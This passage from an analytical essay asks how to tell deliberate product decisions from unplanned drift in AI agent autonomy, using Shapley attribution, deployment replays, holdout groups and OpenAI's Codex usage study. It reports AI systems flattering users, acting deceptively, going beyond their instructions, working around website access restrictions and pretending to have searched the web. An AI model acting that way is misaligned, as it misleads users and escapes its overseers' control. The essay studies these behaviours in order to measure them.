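| Three | 0.62 | 0.38 | +0.14 |

Candour still earns more with any one or two of the changes, but flattery earns more with all three. Testing each change alone would not reveal this reversal, and there would be no gradual rise for anyone to notice, as there would be with the 20 changes of 3%.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it in its launch process. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and decided to launch.

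The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them. Retention tests would have the same weakness for an agent trained to keep users coming back.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

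The episode is good evidence that a capable developer can follow its normal procedure and still ship a behaviour it did not want. It is weaker evidence about drift in autonomy, because the flattery arrived in one update and lasted less than a week. The flattery was also easy to notice because people could read it in the answers. An agent that asks 5% fewer questions may please its users, and few would complain about the missing questions, so a comparable change in autonomy could last much longer.

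OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, to add sycophancy to its tests, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

### Two cases from 2026

Two more recent cases involve behaviour closer to autonomy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was unusually deceptive and willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

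*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps going when a job gets difficult, but the same tendency can lead it to exceed the limits of its task. Training that rewards finished work could produce both persistence and unauthorised behaviour, though only OpenAI's training records could establish whether it did so here.

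In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude taking actions on real websites that its staff had not intended. In some cases it worked around an access restriction. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

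These cases are evidence that models sometimes do more than people authorised, but they can't establish that autonomy is rising in everyday use. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't have lengthened any customer's sessions. Anthropic's cases came from evaluations and its own staff's use, which may differ greatly from customers' use.

Incident reports also lack the number of sessions in which something could have gone wrong. If one session in 100,000 produces an incident, a million sessions produce about 10 and ten million produce about 100, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Counts also depend on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found an incident from January only in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

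Rates are more informative than individual incidents. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI later found GPT-6.1 Astra too willing to exceed its instructions. Such behaviour can apparently fall with one model and return with the next, so a few incidents are weak evidence of its long-run direction.

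A model's tendency to exceed its instructions is also separate from how long it works alone, since an agent can break a rule two minutes into a closely watched session or work all night without breaking any.

### When the AI offers to continue

A change in training can raise autonomy in usage data only if users go along with it. Caro-Burnett's economic model illustrates how that could happen. In the model, users can delegate work up to a limit, but only if the AI offers to continue. The AI knows how reliable it is on the task at hand, but the user doesn't.

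The user and the AI both value good work, but the user could also do the work herself, and the AI ignores what she gives up by handing it over. It therefore offers to continue on some tasks that she would keep if she knew its reliability. Let I be the richness of the interface, κ the AI's general precision and x the user's readiness. The AI offers to continue when its reliability is at least 1/(κ·I·x). An informed user would want it to continue only when its reliability is at least the higher threshold of 1/(κ·I·(x − 1)).

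For example, let κ·I equal 1, and let error-free AI work be worth 2 to the user, compared with 1 for doing the job herself. Errors reduce the value of the AI's work by 1 divided by its reliability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. The autonomy ceiling is 80%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Caro-Burnett's model:

| | AI ignores the user's alternative | AI takes full account of it |
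|---|---|---|
| Lowest reliability at which it offers to continue | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of tasks on which it offers | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Expected share of work delegated | 70% | 50% |
| User's expected payoff, before the price | 1.10 | 1.18 |

In the first column, the user accepts every offer because the AI's work is worth more to her on average than doing the job herself. She would still be better off with the second AI, which does less. Caro-Burnett suggests that a provider could move toward the second column by changing how it evaluates the AI's work. For example, a hospital could credit its claims-review system for passing a claim to a human who would handle it better.

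Conversely, if a provider's new training objective reduces that credit, the delegated share rises from 50% toward 70% with the same ceiling, interface and users. Usage logs would record people accepting more offers, which looks like growing trust. An analyst who knew how often the agent stopped or asked could see that the offers had changed while people's readiness to accept them stayed the same.

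A user who values error-free work at only 1.5 does best to refuse every offer from the AI in the first column, because so many of them are poor, but she would delegate 10% of her work to the AI in the second. A more eager AI can therefore raise autonomy among enthusiasts and lower it among cautious users, so its effect on average autonomy depends on the mix of users. The model also assumes that people know how reliable the AI is on average. Real users may take months to learn this, and may accept too many offers in the meantime.

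### Has a company chosen what its targets produce?

One objection is that none of this is unplanned. A company that trains an agent to finish tasks and ships whatever improves retention has chosen its targets. If longer unattended work is a foreseeable result, the company has chosen that too. Otherwise any firm could avoid responsibility for a result by setting a target and letting optimisation produce it.

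The objection would succeed in Caro-Burnett's model, because the provider knows how users' readiness and the AI's reliability are distributed and anticipates how users and the AI will respond to each product, so it can't be surprised by the average amount of delegation. Real companies have far less information, and an effect that seems obvious afterwards may have been one of many possibilities beforehand.

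Telling whether a company foresaw an effect therefore requires looking at its records. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode contains evidence for both answers. Staff had discussed the risks of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. But the hands-on testers were looking at other things, and the company expected a subtle update. OpenAI seems to have known that sycophancy was a general risk without expecting this update to cause it. On that reading, OpenAI deliberately launched the update, and the flattery was a side effect.

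By the same reasoning, a rise in autonomy would be a deliberate product decision if the company predicted fewer interruptions in a planning document or listed longer unattended work among the expected benefits in a test report. A general awareness that agents are becoming more independent would not be enough, because it doesn't connect the rise to a particular change. A company that didn't foresee the rise can still be at fault for carelessness.

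Relying on records has the same weakness as relying on forecasts, because a company can avoid making either. But a claim of ignorance becomes less believable with each published example. OpenAI said publicly in May 2025 that changes that look good individually can combine into a result it doesn't want. If it now rewarded finished tasks and never checked how often its agents stopped to ask, it would struggle to call the result unforeseeable.

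## Evidence that would show drift no developer chose

Developers don't announce a rise in autonomy that they didn't choose, so an analyst may be tempted to identify it by elimination. This means estimating how much each known cause raised an autonomy indicator, subtracting those amounts from the total rise, and calling the remainder drift.

### Why the remainder is not drift

The remainder, or residual, also includes the effects of decisions the analyst doesn't know about, such as an unannounced feature flag. These decisions can make the residual larger or smaller than the real drift, so it isn't an upper limit on drift. For example, the residual will be too small if the company quietly added a check that makes the agent stop more often.

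The method can fail even when the analyst knows every cause. Suppose a company tracks the share of sessions in which its agent works for half an hour without its user, and the share starts at 30%. A new model alone would raise it to 35%, because permission prompts would still interrupt most sessions. Removing the prompts by default would also raise it to 35% alone, because the old model would keep getting stuck. Together, the two changes raise the share to 50%, an increase of 20 points rather than the 10 you would get by adding their separate effects. The company made both changes deliberately and nobody's habits changed, so none of the increase is drift.

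| Method | Credit to new model | Credit to new default | Left over as "drift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each change alone to the old product | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Add the model first, then the default | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Add the default first, then the model | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Remove each change alone from the new product | 15 | 15 | −10 |

An analyst using the first method reports 10 points of drift, and one using the last method reports minus 10, although both measured correctly. They disagree because 10 of the 20 points come from an interaction between the two changes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares an interaction to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. It would be arbitrary to credit all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last.

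Adding the changes one at a time at least accounts for the full 20 points. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with a similar problem in banks' forecasts, points out that every order gives an exact total, but different orders can credit the same cause with very different amounts. If the changes are added in launch order, the default gets 15 points only because it came second.

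### Shapley's way of sharing the credit

A common solution is to average over all possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a rule for dividing what a group of players gains by cooperating. Let v(S) be the rise that a set of causes S produces together, and k the number of causes. The credit for cause i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

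where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i, and the second is what i adds at that point. The new model comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its credit is ½ × 5 + ½ × 15, or 10 points. The default also gets 10, and nothing is left over.

This division is a convention. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains that averaging over orders is a heuristic whose theoretical support comes from Shapley's axioms. These require, among other things, that the credits add up to the total and that causes with identical contributions get identical credit. They are sensible rules for a fair division, but a company deciding whether to withdraw the default needs to know how far the figure would fall, which is 15 points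 rather than the Shapley value of 10.

Different situations can also produce the same Shapley values. If the model and the default each added 10 points alone and 20 together, each would again get 10, but withdrawing the default would now remove only 10 points. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) similarly objects to averaging because a researcher may want to distinguish cases that have the same average.

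The calculation also needs data on every combination of causes. Seven causes have 128 combinations, and most companies will have tried only a few. If nobody ever used the new default with the old model, the analyst doesn't know what the default adds alone. If its effect alone could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, the default's credit lies between 7.5 and 17.5 and the model's between 2.5 and 12.5. These ranges overlap, so the analyst can't say which mattered more. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) calculates similar bounds for an economic model and has the same difficulty comparing lower tariffs with lower firing costs.

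Even a perfect Shapley calculation can't identify drift, because it divides the rise only among causes that the analyst lists and can switch on and off. If the indicator rose by 26 points and the model and default together explain 20, the other 6 are unexplained and worth investigating. To show that they came from drift, the analyst needs evidence that drift would produce and other explanations would not.

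### A rise while everything else stays fixed

One kind of evidence for drift is that the same people let the agent do more over time while their kinds of work, model version, settings and client version (the release of the program they run) stay the same. The most likely explanation is then that their habits have changed.

A test for drift needs to hold the agent's software constant as well as the model. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired four coding agents with five models and ran them 10,000 times on harmless tasks. In 19.5% of runs, the agent did something it was not authorised to do. The agent's software accounted for 56% of the variation in the rate of overreach, and the model for 21%. The study does not measure how long agents work alone, but it suggests that an update to the agent's software can matter more than a new model.

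Outsiders can date some client changes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how researchers installed 1,911 releases of five coding agents and gave each one the same short prompt. They redirected each release's traffic to their own server, which recorded the first request meant for the main model. Comparing these requests can reveal when a developer changed an agent's standing instructions. The method can't detect a change to the model itself, and it may miss instructions that the agent sends only later in a session.

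An analyst can detect changes on the company's servers by running the same test tasks every week with the same model name, client and settings. If autonomy stays flat in the tests but rises in real users' sessions, the change probably comes from the users. If it rises in both, the company has probably changed something, and its engineers should be able to find out when.

The test prompts have to resemble real ones. When *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, the rate of overreach was 0.0% with prompts that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, and 17.1% in matching scenarios without that statement. Tests with very explicit permissions might therefore show no change even if the agent's behaviour in ordinary use changed a great deal.

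The rise would no longer be evidence of drift if it disappeared among matched sessions or began on the day of a server change. The comparison also can't detect drift caused by training, because that drift arrives with a new model version and the comparison holds the version fixed.

A second check is to compare users with a holdout group that doesn't get the new features. If the indicator rises by 20 points among everyone else and by 6 in the holdout group, the withheld features can't have caused those 6 points, unless people in the group copied colleagues who had them. If the indicator stays flat in the holdout group, that is good evidence against drift from growing trust, because its members gain experience too. The withheld features could still have raised autonomy among everyone else as a side effect. New models usually reach everyone, so the analyst also has to check whether the holdout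 group's model changed.

### Replaying old prompts on new models

An analyst looking for drift that comes from training has to separate changes in the model from changes in what people ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that OpenAI uses before releases. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model answer instead. The users' words are the same, so any difference between the answers comes from the new model, from chance or from flaws in the simulation.

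Researchers applied the method to ChatGPT and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including asking for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. GPT-5.2 did this 45.0 times per 100,000 turns in real use. The rate was 22.6 when GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's old prompts, and 17.6 in real use after GPT-5.4's release. About four fifths of the total fall appeared with the prompts held fixed, so the model seems to have changed much more than the users' requests did.

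This fall is poor evidence of drift, because OpenAI classed the behaviour as a fault and presumably wanted less of it. But training a model to ask fewer needless questions could also make it ask fewer necessary ones, such as which of two databases to delete. If graders counted those separately and found a fall on old prompts, the company would have evidence of a side effect. Three findings would count against drift:

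- The new model guesses right more often, so it needs to ask less.
- The number of questions falls in real use but not on the old prompts, which means that people are asking for different things.
- A planning document written before training predicted the fall.

The simulation underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. They check for this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should reproduce the real rates. They also found that many rates varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model's instructions in the meantime. Two snapshots are therefore too few to establish a trend.

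Replays are harder for agents, which depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions from its employees, using another model to imitate the tools. When that model had enough information about the original session, a model asked to pick out the real version did no better than chance. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method could be used to study any property of a deployed model, so OpenAI could presumably use it to count how often Codex stops to ask. A replay still can't show how a user would react to an agent that asks less.

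Outsiders have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The results were informative about ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of behaviour most relevant to agents than for the rest. Outsiders would need a public collection of recent agent sessions to study autonomy this way.

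### Searching the company's records

These tests can't reveal what the staff intended. To learn that, an auditor needs dated planning documents, descriptions of training rewards, experiment logs and performance targets. Drift is more likely if these records give other reasons for the changes and never mention longer unattended work or fewer questions. A single document that predicted the rise would refute drift. If staff first mentioned the rise months after it began, the date of that mention helps show when the company began to tolerate it.

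How much silence in the records counts for depends on how complete they are. Suppose that, before the search, a deliberate decision and drift seem equally likely. If the company writes down the purpose of a fraction r of its decisions, the chance that there was a decision after an empty search is

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

If r is 90%, the chance falls from 50% to 9%. If r is 40%, it falls only to about 38%. The auditor can estimate r by picking 50 changes at random from the code's history and counting how many have a written purpose. The estimate will be too high if staff avoid writing down the decisions most likely to embarrass them.

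An auditor also has to look for deliberate decisions made outside the product team. At OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting produced almost none of their AI output with Codex in January 2026. The share reached about 20% by early April and then about 75% within a month. Product launches alone might not explain such a steep rise, but an auditor who read only the release notes would have missed another possible cause. Johnston and colleagues mention that the company was running an internal campaign at the time, with training sessions and regular feedback.

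### Tracing a mechanism

Drift becomes much more convincing if someone can explain how it happened and the explanation correctly predicts something new. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins in ChatGPT's answers is a good model, although it concerns vocabulary. It had four steps:

1. Staff looked for where the habit was concentrated. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.
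2. They compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the personality favoured answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.
3. They tested whether the habit was spreading. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction to be nerdy.
4. They looked at what happened after a change. Mentions fell once OpenAI retired the personality in March. They rose again with GPT-5.5, whose training data contained many goblins.

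An investigation of autonomy could follow the same steps. Suppose staff suspect that a reward for finished tasks has taught an agent to ask fewer questions. The drop in questions should be largest for unclear requests and for the kinds of task the reward covered, and it should develop gradually during training. Retraining a copy of the model without the reward should make it ask more questions again. An equal drop on tasks the reward never covered would weaken the explanation, though by less if the habit can spread as the goblins did. Staff should write down these predictions before looking at the data, because almost any pattern can seem to fit afterwards.

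Establishing that the result was unintended requires the records as well as a mechanism. An engineer who wanted fewer questions could have chosen the same reward, and the model would behave the same way.

### What each explanation would leave behind

The table sets the seven explanations for a rise against the main tests:

| Explanation | Same users, tasks, model, client and settings | Holdout group | Old prompts replayed on new models | Company records |
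|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed measure | Sudden rise on the date of the switch | Same sudden rise | No change if one grader scores every model | A new classifier or definition |
| Product decision | No rise | No rise if the group lacks the change | No change if the instructions stay the same | A plan or forecast of more independent work |
| Better model | No rise | Rise if the group gets the model | Fewer questions and better guesses | Capability targets and test results |
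| Different users or tasks | No rise | Rise if its mix changes too | No change | Perhaps an advertising campaign |
| More experienced users | Gradual rise | Gradual rise | No change | Nothing until someone notices |
| Outside scaffolds | Rise only where people use them | Rise only if members use them | No change | Nothing until someone notices |
| Side effect of training or tuning | No rise, because it arrives with a new version | Rise if the group gets that version | Fewer questions without better guesses, if training is the cause | The change, with a different purpose |

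Unplanned drift could come from any of the last three rows. No single column is enough to identify it, so a sceptic who believes every lasting rise results from a decision would reasonably ask for several kinds of evidence together.

The most persuasive evidence of drift through users' habits would combine a rise that lasts for months among the same people under fixed conditions, flat results on the weekly test tasks, and a similar rise in the holdout group. An audit of reasonably complete records should also find no plan or forecast of the rise. Without the test tasks, the sceptic could attribute the rise to an unannounced change on the company's servers. She could also argue, if there were no audit, that the company had designed its permission prompts to wear people down.

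If training caused the drift, the replays should show that the new model asks fewer necessary questions than the old one and guesses no better. Staff should be able to trace the change to a particular reward and reverse it by removing that reward. Documents from before the training should show that the reward was meant for another purpose.

### OpenAI's study of Codex

OpenAI's June 2026 study of Codex is useful for these tests because it reports large increases during months when the company kept changing the product. Johnston and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff and two academics working as paid contractors, used automated classifiers to analyse usage without reading people's messages. They compared users on personal plans, users on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers.

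The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June. The three groups used Codex very differently:

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran two or more agents at once during a week in June | 36% | 33% | 89% |
| Used a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Growth in daily running time at the 99th percentile, spring 2026 | about 50% | about 25% | nearly 88% |

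Running time adds up the hours of all the agents that a person runs in a day, so it doesn't directly measure autonomy. Someone who goes from one agent to three can triple the total even if no agent works longer without its user. The median OpenAI worker's agents ran for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

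In the study, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The data came from a 0.1% sample of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini model estimated the size of each request.

### Bigger requests or more of them?

The share of users with "at least one" large request also rises when people simply send more requests, according to the formula

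share of users = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance per request and n the number of requests. With p at 1%, the share is 4.9% for users who send 5 requests and 39.5% for users who send 50. Johnston and colleagues make a related point about the share of users who try each category of task at least once, which they say captures breadth rather than intensity.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much Codex use would have had to grow for volume alone to explain the results. If everyone sent the same number of requests and p stayed constant, a rise from 2.1% to 25.6% would need about 14 times as many requests per user. Over the same months, the share of users with at least one request worth more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%, which would need less than three times as many. A single increase in volume can't explain both rises, so in this simple model the requests must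 have become larger.

But users differ, which weakens the conclusion. Suppose 30% of users never send a request worth an hour, and the other 70% send 15 times as many requests in May as in December, with the requests staying the same size. The one-hour share then rises from 35.4% to 70%, and the eight-hour share from 2.1% to 25.7%, almost exactly the published figures. A fifteenfold increase would be very large, so some growth in the size of requests seems more likely, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone.

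Errors by the classifier accumulate in the same way. If GPT-5-mini wrongly put one request in 200 above eight hours, 2.5% of users with 5 requests would appear to have made such a request, and 22% of users with 50 requests, even if nobody had. Johnston and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 programming-contest problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the times of the fastest solvers, which suggests it can tell easy problems from hard ones. But contest problems rarely take a whole working day, so the test provides little information about the eight-hour threshold. OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional, not exact.

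Shares per request don't depend on volume, but the study reports them only for May and only by position in a conversation, so they can't show a trend over time. In that month, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. People who start more conversations send more first requests, so the average request can get larger even if they open and continue each conversation just as before.

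### Launches during the study

OpenAI made at least seven changes that could have affected these figures. Its *Codex changelog* (2026) covers December. The spring releases appear in OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) and *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), and in a post by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). OpenAI's other publications give approximate dates for the later models.

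| Date | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex becomes the default model for people signed in with ChatGPT, and Codex turns skills on by default | Longer tasks |
| 2 February 2026 | Mac app for managing several agents, scheduled tasks, access for Free and Go users, and doubled usage limits on paid plans | More requests, more agents at once and different users |
| 4 March | Windows app | Different users and more agents at once |
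| Early March | GPT-5.4 | Longer tasks |
| 16 April | Codex can operate a computer, schedule its own future work and resume it automatically | New kinds of task and fewer prompts from users |
| Late April | Auto-review, in which a second agent can approve actions in the user's place | Fewer pauses |
| By late April | GPT-5.5 | Longer tasks |

The doubled limits make the eight-hour figure especially hard to interpret because they let existing users send more requests. The app also made it easier to start several conversations at once, and so send more first requests. Free and Go users may have had the opposite effect if they sent few requests each. The mix of tasks was also changing. By June, people doing general office work made up about 20% of users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool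 for everyone* (2026).

Several of these launches were plainly deliberate product decisions about autonomy. In February, OpenAI promoted the app as a way to "collaborate with agents over long-running tasks". In April, it announced that Codex could "wake up automatically to continue on a long-term task". If people then gave Codex more independent work, OpenAI intended at least part of the increase.

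The study can't establish how large that part was. Johnston and colleagues describe usage without estimating the effect of each launch, and they attribute the growing complexity of tasks to both better models and people's experience. The data on task size are incomplete for February and March, when OpenAI released both apps and GPT-5.4, so a sudden jump would be hard to see. Comparing the three groups doesn't solve the problem, because the same models and features reached all of them and OpenAI's workers were also the target of the internal campaign.

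It is therefore still unclear how much individual requests grew, whether agents went longer without their users, and whether any of the increase was unplanned. To show how much requests grew, OpenAI could publish the monthly share of all requests above eight hours for people who have used Codex since December, along with the number of requests and new conversations per person. To show whether agents went longer without their users, it could report how long they work between one human input and the next, separately for each model and client version. Finding out whether any of the increase was unplanned would also require the forecasts that staff made before each launch.
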